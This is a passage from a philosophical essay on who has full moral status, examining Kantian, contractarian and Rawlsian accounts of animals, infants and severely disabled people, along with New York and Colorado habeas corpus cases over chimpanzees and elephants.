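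But Kant thinks that people owe all these duties to themselves, because cruelty to animals dulls their sympathy with suffering and so weakens a disposition that helps them act morally toward other people. Someone who believes he owes it to his horse not to starve it has mistaken a duty to himself for a duty to the horse. Kant thinks people can make the same mistake about plants and beautiful objects in nature, though caring for a plant cultivates a love of beauty rather than sympathy.

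The American philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that a Kantian view would permit a man to torture a dog in secret, provided that he distinguished animals from people so clearly that he never became cruel to people. *The place of animals in Kantian ethics* (Birch 2019), a review of Korsgaard's book, defends Kant by arguing that the man has a duty to himself to cultivate sympathy, and that he violates it by weakening his sympathy, even if no human ever suffers as a result. Nozick's objection is stronger against an interpretation mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on which the reason to avoid cruelty to animals is that it might lead people to mistreat humans.

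Now suppose that the man has never been able to feel sympathy and never will, so torturing the dog cannot wear his sympathy down. Birch concludes that on Kant's view he breaks no duty by torturing it, and calls the view "abominable" because it makes the duty depend on psychological facts that could have been otherwise. An ordinary man would be in the same position if he knew that some drug would leave his character unchanged. If tormenting dogs turned out to make people gentler with each other, Kant's reason against it would become a reason to do it.

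Kant made one remark that might cover the man in the cellar. He told his students that tormenting animals is "demeaning to ourselves", which could mean that cruelty is unworthy of a rational being whatever its effect on him. On that reading, Kant would have to explain why tormenting a dog is demeaning and smashing a wine glass is not. The obvious answer is that the dog's pain matters and the glass feels none, but Kant cannot give this answer without allowing that there is a reason to spare the dog for its own sake.

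Korsgaard also doubts that anyone can sincerely love an animal, or be grateful to it, while believing that it has no claim on them. Birch thinks this objection is less serious. He replies that Kant could ask for these feelings without the belief that the animal has a claim on us, a sort of imitation gratitude, though he adds that this makes the view look uglier.

If newborns are outside Kant's line, indirect duties are all that protects them as well.

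### Kain's defense of universal human status

Kant thought of newborns as persons, not things. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he says that parents have brought a person into the world without his consent and must therefore try to make him content with his condition. They may not destroy their child as if he were something they had made or owned. Kant counted children as passive citizens, along with women, apprentices and house servants, whose rights the law protects although they have no vote. He is harsher about infants born outside marriage. He says such a child has slipped into the commonwealth like contraband, so the state can ignore its existence and even its killing. But this argument is about marriage and the law, not the infant's lack of reason.

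Kant's remarks on severe mental impairment are few and grim. In the *Anthropology* (1798) he describes people so mentally deficient that they can at most imitate simple mechanical tasks, and says their condition is better called an absence of soul than a sickness of it. Interpreters disagree about how much weight to give this passage, and some think his view allows for human beings who are not persons.

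The philosopher Patrick Kain argues that Kant had a principled basis for granting moral status to every human being. On this interpretation, moral status depends on having the predisposition to personality, whether or not it has developed. Part of the reason lies in Kant's theory of living things. Kant thought that organisms have their predispositions from their origin, and that all human beings share the same original ones because they come from a common stock. In his view, circumstances can prevent a predisposition from developing but cannot create a new one.

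The other part comes from Kant's account of freedom. He thought it impossible to understand how a physical process could produce a free being. If that is right, growing up cannot turn a thing into a person, so any free adult must have been a person from the start. On this view, a newborn is a person whose reason has not yet appeared, and someone with a lifelong cognitive disability has the same predisposition to reason, but something has kept it from developing.

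This would give Kant a reply to the argument from marginal cases that doesn't rely on biology alone, because the human subject in the hepatitis trial would have a predisposition that the chimpanzee lacks. But nobody can observe a predisposition that never shows itself, so Horta's complaint about souls applies to it too. Kant's reason for believing in it also depends on a theory of freedom that many philosophers who otherwise admire his ethics reject. Modern biology doesn't give it much support either, because in some severe genetic disorders the instructions for building an ordinary brain were faulty from conception, and nothing outside the organism interfered with its development. One can still make a different argument from Kant's, and perhaps a good one, that the person belongs to a kind whose members normally reason.

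The reasoning also applies before birth. If no natural process can turn a thing into a person, an embryo that will become a free adult is already a person. Some people will welcome this conclusion, but a Kantian who wants to protect newborns while permitting early abortion cannot use Kain's argument.

*The problem of the Kantian line* keeps Kant's line around rational agents and looks for moral reasons that persons have to treat children much as they treat each other. One reason is that children learn to take responsibility and control themselves only if adults begin to treat them as responsible. Another is that nobody can tell exactly when a child becomes a person. Similarly, if one bead in a basket were a natural pearl that looked just like the others, you would keep the whole basket safe. The article concedes that both arguments justify only a kind of pretense, in which adults treat children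 as persons without believing that they are, and it also appeals to children's potential.

The training argument does not protect a person who will never become a rational agent, however people treat her. The pearl argument can protect her, because it is often very hard to know what a person who does not speak can think, as the dispute between Kittay and McMahan showed. But it protects her only as long as the doubt lasts, and it would protect an ape in the same way if there were serious doubt about what the ape can think.

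### Respect for fragments of reason

In a 1998 paper, Wood proposed revising Kant's theory by rejecting what he calls the personification principle, the idea that one respects rational nature only by respecting it in a person. He argues that people should also respect rational nature "in the abstract", which means respecting fragments of it, and the conditions necessary for it, in beings who are not persons. His examples include small children and people who temporarily or permanently lack the capacity to set ends because of impairment or illness. He also includes animals because they have some of the capacities on which human reason depends, such as the ability to suffer.

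Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher who works on Kant, replied to Wood in the same year. According to *The problem of the Kantian line*, she agrees that Kantians can drop the words of the formula that confine respect to humanity "in your own person or in the person of any other". But she doubts that Kant's argument for the unconditional value of rational beings extends easily to all animals, and thinks his indirect duties already require some consideration for their welfare, though they give animals no rights. So a Kantian could drop the words and still put animals well below human beings.

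*The problem of the Kantian line* raises three objections to Wood's amendment. The first is that it doesn't follow from Kant's principle. Every being with rational nature is already a person, so dropping the reference to persons adds nobody, and a requirement to respect rational nature does not entail a requirement to respect its fragments. This seems right, but it shows only that Wood needs a separate argument for respecting the fragments. The second objection is that oxygen is a necessary condition of human reason, yet nobody owes it respect. Wood could reply, as the article allows, that he means mental capacities.

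The article presents its last objection as the most serious. Beings outside the line are not subject to the moral law, so if children were outside it, they would do nothing morally wrong by using adults for target practice. Wood's amendment explains why adults must not shoot children but not why children must not shoot adults. That is true, but it hardly seems a fault in an account of who has moral status, since a being can have moral status without being a moral agent. Older children are partly responsible for what they do, and a Kantian needs to explain how responsibility can come in degrees, but the case for protecting these children doesn't depend on that explanation.

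Wood's proposal has a different problem with newborns, because it doesn't settle how much protection a fragment of rational nature gives a being. If any fragment gives full protection, a mouse that can suffer has the same claim not to be killed as an adult human being. If protection depends on how many fragments a being has, an adult dog seems to deserve more than a newborn child, because the dog remembers more, understands more and pursues its aims more skillfully. To put the newborn above the dog, Wood would have to count what the child will become. He would need a different argument to put a person who will never reason above the dog.

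### Korsgaard's fellow creatures

Korsgaard agrees with Kant that other animals are not rational. A puppy that meets a porcupine learns to avoid porcupines, but a rational animal is also aware *that* she is afraid and inclined to run away, and can ask whether she should. McLear (2020), in a review of Korsgaard's *Fellow Creatures*, doubts that this is the right place to draw the line. He cites experiments in which dolphins, chimpanzees, monkeys and rats had to tell patterns apart. The animals could skip a trial to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer, and they skipped hard trials in much the same way as people who say they are unsure. If reason is control over one's own thinking, rather than the ability to think of oneself as a thinker, then a Kantian might count many more animals as rational. Newborns have very little control of that kind, so this account would not help them, and it would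 probably count a rat as rational before a baby.

In her own argument for including animals, Korsgaard accepts that only rational beings make moral law. She thinks Kant treated two senses of "end in itself" as one. In the first sense, an end in itself can take part in making moral law. In the second, it has legitimate claims that every rational being must recognize. Her model is Kant's category of passive citizens. Suppose only men can vote, and they pass a law guaranteeing everyone free speech. A woman had no part in making the law, but she can appeal to it against a man who tries to silence her. In the same way, a moral law that only rational beings can make might protect beings who cannot make it.

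Whether it does protect them depends on what rational beings commit themselves to when they act. Korsgaard argues that they commit themselves to more than Kant noticed. A summary of her reasoning might go like this:

1. A rational being pursues an end only if she takes it to be worth pursuing.
2. Nothing is good in itself before anyone cares about it. What she has to go on is that some things are good or bad *for her*.
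3. So when she treats what is good for her as worth pursuing, and expects others to respect it, she treats herself as someone who matters.
4. Many of these things, such as food, comfort and freedom from pain, are good for her because she is an animal, and would be good for her if she could not reason.
5. Other animals also have things that are good or bad for them, so she cannot consistently claim that hers matter and theirs do not.

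Korsgaard concludes that all animals are ends in themselves. By "animal" she means a creature that experiences its own condition as good or bad, and Birch suggests that "sentient being" would be a clearer term. Jellyfish and sponges may well not qualify, and Birch describes the status of fish, molluscs and arthropods as still debated. A newborn would qualify if he can feel pain, and a woman with the most severe cognitive disability would qualify if she is conscious, whether or not she can reason. Korsgaard regards infants and severely disabled people as rational beings, but her argument about animals would include them even if they were not. It would not include an infant with anencephaly.

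If a mouse is an end in itself, nobody may treat it as a mere instrument. It is still not entitled to everything that a person is, since much of what people owe each other concerns choices that a mouse does not make. Korsgaard gives up the idea that human beings are the only animals that are ends in themselves, for a reason that Kant might have had to take seriously.

McLear doubts that Korsgaard has removed the indirectness that people dislike in Kant. On her theory, the fact that something is bad for a pig doesn't by itself give anyone, even the pig, a reason to act. It becomes a reason only through the commitments of reflective beings. Factory farming is then wrong because it conflicts with something human beings endorse when they value their own good, so its wrongness still seems to depend on a fact about human beings. But Korsgaard thinks reasons to spare other people also come from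 the lawmaking of rational beings, so the objection, if it is good, is mostly an objection to Kantian ethics in general. It also doesn't settle who is included, because a duty can be owed to the pig even if it comes from the commitments of people.

Birch's criticism is more fundamental, because he denies that rational beings have to take step 4. He accepts that people can and often do value themselves as sentient creatures, but Korsgaard's method is to show what people *must* suppose in order to act rationally at all. A strict Kantian could say that he has to value food, comfort and freedom from pain only because he cannot reason well without them. Sex for pleasure doesn't fit this explanation, but Birch replies that people need not regard it as good, and that Kant didn't. Korsgaard calls it arbitrary to value only the rational part of oneself. Birch grants that doing so would be austere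 and self-denying, but argues that an austere person can still act rationally.

This reply gives a strange account of ordinary pain. A woman with a mild toothache can still reason perfectly well, and she takes an aspirin because her tooth hurts, not to protect her capacity for choice. But Birch's argument requires only that she could ignore the toothache without ceasing to be rational, and it seems that she could.

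In *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, Kahn examines a related reply open to the strict Kantian. The Kantian could admit that he cares about his pain as such, and add that he cares about it because it is the pain of a rational being. Korsgaard answers that anyone who said this would be lying or deceiving himself. Her example is someone who is about to lose his reason permanently and can decide now whether he will be tortured afterward. She thinks nobody could sincerely say, on reflection, that the torture wouldn't matter.

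Kahn thinks some people could be sincerely indifferent to being tortured after losing their reason. When he asks students whether they should be afraid of torture that will follow the complete erasure of their memories, only a few say yes, and he thinks losing one's reason would be an even more profound loss. He also notes that people care what happens to their own corpses without thinking that corpses in general are ends in themselves, so caring about one's future body may not support Korsgaard's conclusion that animals are ends in themselves.

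The classroom evidence is weak, as it concerns memory and comes from Kahn's own teaching experience rather than a survey. Some students may also have thought that the person who woke up after the erasure would be somebody else, so that their answers show only that they were not afraid for themselves. Presumably they would still not think it permissible to torture that person. The corpse is not a close parallel either, since it feels nothing. Still, Korsgaard's argument appeals to consistency, so it can persuade only people who already care about their own pain apart from their reason. Someone who did not care what happened to him once his reason was gone could refuse to care about a newborn's pain without contradicting himself.

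## Morality as a bargain between those who can repay

A man who cares nothing for a newborn's pain may still need other people to trade with him, work beside him and leave his house alone while he sleeps, and they will want something in return. Contractarians try to build morality out of this need. The best-known modern attempt is *Morals by Agreement* (1986), by the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier. Moore, in *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality*, describes the book's central aim as deriving principles of morality, or justice, from a rational agent who is self-interested and "non-tuist". A non-tuist bargainer takes no interest in the interests of the person he is bargaining with. Gauthier knew that real people have affections, but he wanted rules that they would have reason to follow even with people they don't care about.

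### Two adults and a gain of ten

Suppose Ana and Ben can each produce 10 units of whatever they want by working alone, or a total of 30 by working together. Cooperation adds 10 units. Neither will accept less than 10, so the most either can hope for is 20, a gain of 10. Under Gauthier's rule, each gives up the same proportion of his or her largest possible gain. Here each gives up half, and both end up with 15.

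Ana and Ben need not be equals. If Ana could make 16 alone and Ben only 4, they would still split the extra 10 evenly and finish with 21 and 9. Ben gets much less because he could make less alone, but he is still part of the agreement because Ana does better with him than without him. His place therefore depends heavily on how people organize the work. If Ben uses a wheelchair and the workshop is up a flight of stairs, he may add nothing there, though he would add a good deal on the ground floor.

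In the earlier case, where each makes 10 alone, each may be tempted to cheat once they have agreed. The table gives invented payoffs, with Ana's figure first.

| | Ben keeps the agreement | Ben breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana keeps the agreement | 15, 15 | 4, 22 |
| Ana breaks it | 22, 4 | 10, 10 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana gets more this time by breaking the agreement, and the same goes for Ben. Two people who always take the better immediate payoff therefore end up with 10 each. Gauthier argues that it is rational to become someone who keeps such agreements with others who will keep them too. He thinks people can partly tell who will keep an agreement. Suppose everyone else is honest and cooperates only with partners who seem honest. An honest Ana gets 15. A dishonest Ana gets 22 when she fools someone and 10 when she doesn't, so she does better by being dishonest only if she fools people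 more than five times in twelve. Gauthier thinks self-interest can thus give people a reason to accept moral constraints.

Now suppose Ana meets Clara, who has had a disability since birth that prevents her from working or making agreements. Clara produces nothing alone, and looking after her would take 4 of Ana's 10. Together they still have only 10, so anything Clara receives leaves Ana with less than she would have had without an agreement. The care may benefit Clara far more than it burdens Ana, and a utilitarian would count that. As a bargainer, Ana agrees only if she ends up with more than 10, which no division allows.

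Ana also has no reason to leave Clara alone. Suppose Clara has inherited a cottage worth 5 to Ana. Ana leaves Ben's property alone because she wants his cooperation, but Clara has no cooperation to offer or withdraw. Ana therefore gains 5 by taking the cottage and, if nobody else objects, loses nothing. Gauthier does forbid people to bring to the bargain advantages they got by making the other party worse off. But his reason is that nobody would willingly keep an agreement built on robbery, and Clara was never going to be a party to the agreement. So the theory gives her no claim to aid and no claim against robbery or killing, and protection against killing is the main part of full moral status.

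Gauthier accepts that animals, the unborn and people with some congenital disabilities fall outside a morality tied to mutual benefit, and Cohen (2008), in *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts*, cites the passage where he says so as an admission. Old people do not raise the same difficulty for Gauthier, because they earned their care through earlier work.

Contractarians leave Clara out because even a hypothetical agreement with her would offer Ana nothing. Eggers, in *Applied Ethics*, calls it misguided to think she is excluded because she cannot expressly consent, since modern contractarians such as Gauthier have a purely hypothetical agreement in mind.

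The bargain excludes a plough horse for a different reason. The farmer and the horse may both do better together, since the horse gets food and shelter and the farmer gets his field ploughed. But the farmer can get this without any agreement, and the horse cannot agree to restrain itself in return for the farmer's restraint. Cohen allows that animals able to agree to mutual restraint might count as parties, but he sees little convincing evidence that any can.

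A newborn, unlike Clara, will probably grow up to produce something, and an adult who expected a share of it would have a reason to raise him. But a stranger who finds him abandoned in the railway station can expect no share, and if the stranger lets him die, the child will never be able to withhold anything from the stranger in return.

### Parents at the table

Many bargainers are parents, which offers a way to extend the agreement's protection to Clara. Non-tuism rules out concern for the other party to the bargain, but Ana can still bargain with Ben on behalf of a third person she loves. Suppose Clara is Ana's daughter, and Ana refuses any agreement that leaves Ben free to rob or hurt Clara. Without an agreement, Ben could make his 10 and also take Clara's cottage, worth 3 to him, for 13 in total. With the agreement he gets 15 and leaves the cottage alone, so he accepts. If the cottage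 were worth more than 5 to him, Ana would have to offer him a larger share.

Cohen builds concern of this kind into the theory with a distinction he takes largely from the philosopher Christopher Morris. Parties who can exchange restraint with each other have primary moral standing, and they can confer secondary moral standing on others. Cohen thinks contractarians can in this way owe consideration directly to infants, even though infants cannot bind themselves in return. He thinks a similar one-sided constraint might hold between people and some animals. The British philosopher Peter Carruthers also relies on relatives' attachments, but in a contractualist theory.

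If Cohen is right, Ben owes his duty to Clara herself, whereas the neighbor's duty not to kick your dog is indirect. But Ben has this duty only because one of the contractors cared enough to ask for it. Cohen says the agreement can change as the contractors or their circumstances change. He also allows that an animal's advocates may have too little influence to give the other contractors a reason to accept rules protecting it. For example, he suggests that people may owe nothing directly to the Gila monster, a venomous lizard, but might still forbid destroying it needlessly because its saliva yields compounds useful for treating diabetes.

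Human beings can also have too few advocates. The agreement can still protect many orphans, because parents know that they will die. Ana will want Ben's promise to hold after her death, when Clara may have nobody else.

Protection that depends on parents' demands does less for someone whose parents never asked. Imagine a man, disabled like Clara from birth, whose parents left him at an institution in his first week and whom nobody has visited since. No party will refuse to sign an agreement that leaves him out. The parties might still include him because a rule protecting everyone is simpler than a rule with exceptions. But this exception would be easy to apply, since the institution knows which residents have no family, and it would save the cost of his bed.

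The contractarian's best reply is probably that many people would be horrified if anyone killed a man who cannot repay others, even though they have never met him. Bargainers may have preferences about strangers, and if enough of them share this one, they can insist on a rule that protects him. In a kind society that may be enough. But his safety depends on how many people would be horrified and how much bargaining power they have, and a popular breed of dog might be safer than he is. If the people around him were indifferent, a contractarian would have no grounds for calling their treatment of him unjust.

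### Insurance against one's own impairment

Bargainers who care only about themselves can also agree to protect dependent people, because any of them may become dependent. Suppose one adult in twenty will become permanently unable to work and need care costing 20 units. A group of twenty can expect to cover that cost by paying one unit each, which most people would think worthwhile. If Ben then has a stroke and can no longer speak or remember the agreement, the others still owe him care because he took part while he could.

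The man in the institution could never have insured against his disability, because he was born with it. The others know that they were not born with it, so a policy covering it would only ever benefit someone else. Only people who might still have children have a selfish or family reason to buy one. This is some improvement on relying on attachment alone, because a couple who insure their future children do so before they know which child they will have. The policy might still pay for a son they later abandon, but a son whose parents never bought it gets nothing.

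Gauthier's parties know their own talents and have no reason to choose as if they didn't. If they had to choose without knowing whether they had been born disabled, insurance would cover everyone.

Gauthier could also reply that there is more to a good life than justice, and that anyone who feels kindly toward the man is free to help him. But on this view, someone who did not feel kindly could kill him without injustice, as long as nobody with bargaining power minded. Most people would sooner doubt that justice must benefit everyone it binds than accept this.

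### Rights in exchange for duties

American judges have used a related idea, that rights depend on duties, to decide who is a legal person, meaning a being that can hold legal rights. A judge can decide this without deciding who has moral status. But like Gauthier, judges who use this idea have to account for infants, who cannot bear duties.

The cases concern habeas corpus, a procedure for asking a court whether a confinement is lawful. In December 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, a nonprofit organization, asked a New York court to issue a writ of habeas corpus for Tommy, a captive chimpanzee in Gloversville. It submitted expert statements that chimpanzees are self-aware and autonomous. The court refused. On appeal, Peters (2014) wrote for a unanimous panel in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* that society extends rights in exchange for an express or implied agreement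 to accept social responsibilities. Chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or answer for their actions, so the panel thought it inappropriate to give them a right to liberty. On this reasoning, corporations can be legal persons because they bear duties in exchange for their rights.

Peters drew partly on an article by the law professor Richard Cupp about children, chimpanzees and the argument from marginal cases. In a footnote answering that argument, Peters conceded that some humans are less able than others to bear duties, but wrote that this made no difference because "collectively, human beings possess the unique ability to bear legal responsibility."

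The footnote covers every human being, but it abandons the idea of an exchange. Ana's ability to keep a promise gives Clara nothing to offer in return. If members of society receive rights for accepting duties, there must be some other reason to give rights to a person who accepts none, and the fact that other human beings accept duties is not one. In *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood*, Wise, who was one of the Project's lawyers, called the court's ground unprecedented.

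The Project filed again for Tommy and for Kiko, a chimpanzee whose owners allegedly kept him caged in a storefront in Niagara Falls. This time it argued directly that infants cannot understand duties and comatose people are not sentient, yet both have rights. Its expert evidence, including a statement by the primatologist Jane Goodall, described chimpanzees that plan, adopt orphans and ostracize group members who violate norms. Webber (2017), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, held for another unanimous panel that the new petitions merely repeated old ones. The opinion also rejected the argument about infants and comatose people because it "ignores the fact that these are still human beings, members of the human community."

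Webber also observed, correctly, that nobody had suggested that a chimpanzee charged with a crime could be fit to stand trial. But an infant or a comatose man could not be fit either. In the discussion of duties, only the appeal to the human community distinguishes them from Tommy.

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, declined to hear the case in 2018. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, Judge Fahey (2018) agreed with the refusal because the petitions were repetitive, but criticized the lower court's reasoning. He pointed out that nobody thinks it improper to seek habeas corpus for one's infant child or for a parent with dementia. Citing Regan, he wrote that a being can be wronged, and may have a right to redress, without being a moral agent. In his view, the lower court's conclusion rested only on the fact that a chimpanzee is not human.

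Fahey still reasoned partly by species. He accepted that every human being has intrinsic dignity, and thought that a chimpanzee's right to liberty would depend on "the intrinsic nature of chimpanzees as a species". Under that test a chimpanzee with severe brain damage would presumably keep whatever right other chimpanzees had, just as a disabled human being keeps hers. A moral individualist would instead consider Tommy's own characteristics.

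### Happy the elephant

In 2018 the Project petitioned a court to move Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived for decades at the Bronx Zoo, to a sanctuary. The New York Appellate Division ruled against her in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2020) and refused to treat Webber's remarks on who can be a person as asides. The Court of Appeals then rejected the petition by five votes to two.

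Chief Judge DiFiore (2022), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, accepted that elephants' intelligence is essentially undisputed. She held that it does not determine who may use the writ of habeas corpus, which protects "the right to liberty of humans because they are humans". This protects infants and comatose people whatever their abilities. But she also repeated that legal personhood often goes with the capacity to assume duties, and wrote that animals cannot bear them, "neither individually nor collectively". This reasoning again depends on the word "collectively" to include humans who cannot bear duties individually.

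She also had practical objections. A right to liberty for autonomous animals might disrupt farming, medical research and pet ownership, and she saw no clear standard for deciding which species would qualify. She noted that judges who chose species by intelligence would be using a test they could never apply to human beings.

Judge Rowan Wilson, who dissented, thought the majority had confused who can confer rights with who can hold them. Elephants cannot confer rights on people, but people constantly confer rights on animals. A law that forbids people to capture eagles, for example, places a duty on people and gives eagles a corresponding right not to be captured. The eagles do not have to know about the law, just as a baby does not have to know about the law that protects it from neglect.

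He then argued that if only those able to take on responsibilities could have rights, social contract theory could not explain the rights of children or profoundly disabled adults. Pointing out that they belong to the human species does not help, because nothing in the theory lets some members of a species bind others without their consent. This is a good reply to the appeal to "collective" ability in *Lavery*. A defender could say that the able members are only conferring a benefit on the others, not binding them. But if they can do that for human beings who give nothing in return, they could do it for elephants, and the defender would have to explain why they should choose one group and not the other.

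Wilson says we grant rights to children and disabled people because "we, as a society, want to." People may do so from charity, religious belief or fear of eugenics, and he says the motive does not matter. This seems correct as an account of how legal rights arise, and it lets the man in the institution have as many rights as anyone. As an account of moral status, it has the same weakness as the bargain, because on this view a society that stopped wanting to protect him would not be making a mistake. But Wilson calls some confinements unjust even when they break no statute, so he presumably thinks there are reasons behind what a society ought to want.

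He is less convincing when he questions what it means to bear responsibilities. He cites an estimate that 70 percent of Americans have committed an offense for which they could go to jail, and says that Happy is responsible enough not to trample her keepers. But people who commit an offense have broken a duty, and only someone capable of having duties can do that. Happy's gentleness may show self-control without showing that she could be held accountable for losing it.

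Wilson had stronger evidence in the history of habeas corpus. Judges had used the writ to free enslaved people, whom the law treated as property, and to remove children from abusive fathers. DiFiore called the comparison "odious". She also objected that the writ frees people from unlawful confinement, whereas Happy could only move from one enclosure to another. Wilson replied that judges had often used it to transfer children from one guardian to another. A small child cannot be released into the street any more than an elephant can, but the courts never concluded from this that the child had no liberty to protect.

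Judge Jenny Rivera, who also dissented, put more weight on Happy's autonomy. She wrote that confinement harms Happy simply because Happy is an autonomous being, however well the zoo follows the rules. Rivera did not say that autonomy is the only ground for a right to liberty. If it were, infants would have no such right, because they are not autonomous in that sense.

The Project also lost *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), a Colorado Supreme Court case about five elderly African elephants. All six participating justices ruled against it. The state's habeas statute applies to "any person", which the justices took to mean human beings, and they thought legislators would have said so plainly if they had meant to include animals. They mentioned a Connecticut ruling that elephants cannot bear the duties of the social compact, but their conclusion did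 not depend on it. Habeas protections, they wrote, "flow from the status of being a person", not from passing a test of autonomy.

Under that rule, a newborn and the man in the institution have the same access to the writ as the justices, whether or not anyone cares about them or expects anything from them. The justices did not have to justify the rule because they were reading a statute. A philosopher who wants to keep the rule has to explain why being human should matter so much without relying on what humans can give each other in return.

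## Rawls and Carruthers: agreement behind a veil of ignorance

Gauthier's parties know what each of them can do, so Ben finishes with 9 units to Ana's 21 and Clara gets nothing. The American philosopher John Rawls thought that fair principles could not depend on luck in people's abilities. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), he imagines an "original position" in which people choose principles for the basic institutions of their society without knowing what place they will occupy in it. A "veil of ignorance" hides their sex, race, class, talents and values from them. They know general facts about psychology and economics, and each wants to do as well as she can. But since she does not know who she is, she has to consider how the principles would treat anyone she might turn out to be.

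Suppose Ana and Ben must choose a tax before they know which of them is more talented. With no tax, the more talented one finishes with 21 and the other with 9. A heavy tax makes their incomes equal, but the more talented one works less and each finishes with 12. A moderate tax leaves them with 16 and 13. Rawls thinks they would choose the moderate tax, because the poorer of the two does best under it. He calls the general rule the difference principle, which allows inequalities of income and wealth only if they benefit the worst-off group. He thinks they would also agree to equal basic liberties for everyone, which take priority over the difference principle.

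If Ana did not know whether she would be Clara, she would presumably insist on protecting Clara too. But Rawls lets the parties know that they will not be Clara.

### Two moral powers

The parties choose for what Rawls calls moral persons, beings with two capacities that he later named the moral powers. The first is the capacity for a conception of the good, meaning a rational plan of life, and the second is the capacity for a sense of justice, meaning a normally effective desire to act on principles of justice. Anyone who has both to a minimum degree has a claim to equal justice, and having more of either doesn't strengthen that claim. Neither power depends on biology, so a Martian or a machine could have both.

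Rawls includes infants by counting the capacity whether or not a being has developed it yet. He notes that people think infants have basic rights, which parents exercise for them. He also thinks that accidents should not decide who gets justice, so he extends it to everyone who could take part in the agreement "were it not for fortuitous circumstances". He treats people who have temporarily lost their capacities the same way. He admits that none of this is literally an argument, but says it seems the natural way to complete his theory.

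Rawls adds that people more or less permanently without the two powers "may present a difficulty", but he does not examine it. This is surprising, because a disability from birth looks like a clear case of a fortuitous circumstance. On a generous reading, the formula that covers infants already covers Clara. But he also says that a few individuals lack even the potential for moral personality, and the formula may not cover them.

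Rawls leaves open whether someone must have the two powers to be owed justice. He thinks it would be unwise in practice to withhold justice from people who lack them, but his reason concerns the institutions rather than those people: "the risk to just institutions would be too great."

In his later work Rawls assumed that all citizens can be fully cooperating members of society over a complete life, and put aside "for the time being" permanent disabilities severe enough to prevent this. Stark (2007), in *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice*, points out that this excludes, besides Clara, people who have both moral powers but whose physical disabilities would prevent them from working at the present level of technology, even in a society that tried to accommodate them. Yet Rawls says elsewhere that the two powers are enough to make someone an equal member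 of society. Stark thinks he made the assumption to postpone questions about health care, but it also postpones the question of what income and wealth these people should have.

Rawls knew that he could not postpone the matter forever. *The problem of the Kantian line* quotes a note from *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001) in which he takes it as obvious that people have a duty toward all human beings, "however severely handicapped". The open question for him is how much this duty weighs against other basic claims. He wrote that if nobody could extend his theory to answer this question, philosophers would have to see whether the theory "must be rejected rather than supplemented by some other conception". Stark observes that Rawls does not say whether the duty is one of justice.

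### By whom and for whom

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that Rawls could not simply add severely disabled people to his theory later. In her view, he had merged the question of who designs a society's principles with the question of whom they are for. Only beings who can reason can design principles, but they can design them for others as well as themselves. Rawls has the parties choose principles for their own life together, so anyone who cannot be a party is left out from the start.

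Judge Wilson makes much the same point by distinguishing those who can confer rights from those who can hold them, and the distinction seems right. It means that a theory of agreement need not leave Clara out, but it gives no reason to include her and doesn't settle whether to include Happy. Nussbaum replaces the agreement as the starting point with a list of capabilities, such as health, play and friendship, that a just society would secure for every citizen. She extends a similar approach to animals.

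A follower of Rawls could reply that the agreement is meant to justify principles to the people who have to obey them, and nobody can justify a principle to Clara or expect her to obey it. Stark accepts that nobody owes Clara a justification, but thinks Clara still has claims of justice, and tries to meet them while keeping most of Rawls's theory.

The simplest repair would be to tell the parties that they might turn out to be unable to cooperate. Stark rejects it because the difference principle would then distribute income regardless of who had helped produce it or who had unusual needs, and she thinks both matter. Instead, she keeps the assumption of full cooperation in the original position and drops it at a later stage of Rawls's theory, when the parties write a constitution. They then have to imagine that they might be unable to cooperate, so they guarantee an income to cover food,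 housing, clothing and transport. Some of them will in effect be trustees for people without the two moral powers.

The parties would want this income to be as high as the difference principle allows, and that principle still applies only to those who cooperate. Suppose that raising Clara's support from 8 units to 10 required taxes that cut the poorest worker's income from 13 to 12. Stark's proposal would rule this out, even though Clara would still be poorer than that worker.

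Stark's proposal is about income, while the core of full moral status is protection against being killed. She assumes that Rawls's equal liberties cover people who cannot cooperate, but sets aside the problem that nobody represented them when the parties chose those liberties. She describes the people she wants to include as those who would be willing to cooperate if they had no impairments. This excludes chimpanzees, but only because she counts Clara's incapacity as an impairment and a chimpanzee's as normal.

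Henry Richardson argued, in reply to Nussbaum, that the original position can itself yield principles for severely disabled people. Christie Hartley proposed a wider idea of contribution than Rawls's, on which many people with serious cognitive disabilities contribute to society through their relationships with others. This would include many people whom Rawls set aside, but including someone who cannot respond to others at all would still require another argument.

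### Carruthers on who makes the rules

Peter Carruthers thinks that a contractualist can give all human beings full protection without appointing trustees for any of them. Carruthers (1992), in *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of his book *The Animals Issue*, applies Rawls's veil of ignorance to the whole of morality. Rawls had claimed less for his theory, and the philosopher David Boonin-Vail, in *Contractarianism Gone Wild*, quotes him as saying that a contract theory seems to leave out how people should treat animals and the rest of nature.

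Carruthers sets a demanding test for being a party to the agreement. In a later essay with the same title as his book *The Animals Issue*, he says a rational agent can govern its behavior by universal rules, such as a rule against lying, and can weigh the good and bad effects of a whole community adopting a rule. He thinks no animal can do this, probably not even a chimpanzee. He grants that most animals have beliefs and desires and can suffer, and assumes for the sake of argument that their suffering is conscious.

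Carruthers holds that moral rules are the ones rational agents would agree on to govern their dealings with each other. No moral truths exist before they agree, so they have to choose from self-interest. Each knows that she is a rational agent but not which one, so she makes sure that the rules protect every rational agent. She has no such reason to protect a being she could not turn out to be, so animals have no direct moral standing.

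Carruthers reaches the same result from T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, in which people know who they are and look for rules that nobody could reasonably reject. An animal lover might want to reject a rule that ignores animals. He replies that if her strong feelings were a good enough reason, other people could use theirs to reject rules that let her dress or worship as she likes.

Someone could propose that a few of the parties act as trustees for animals, as a lawyer may represent a pet in a dispute over a will. Carruthers has three objections. The trustees would have no reason to settle for less than equality between animals and humans, which he thinks nobody would accept. The same proposal would allow trustees for mountains and ancient buildings. His main objection is that the parties would appoint trustees only if they already believed animals deserved protection, and the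 agreement is supposed to explain where such beliefs come from.

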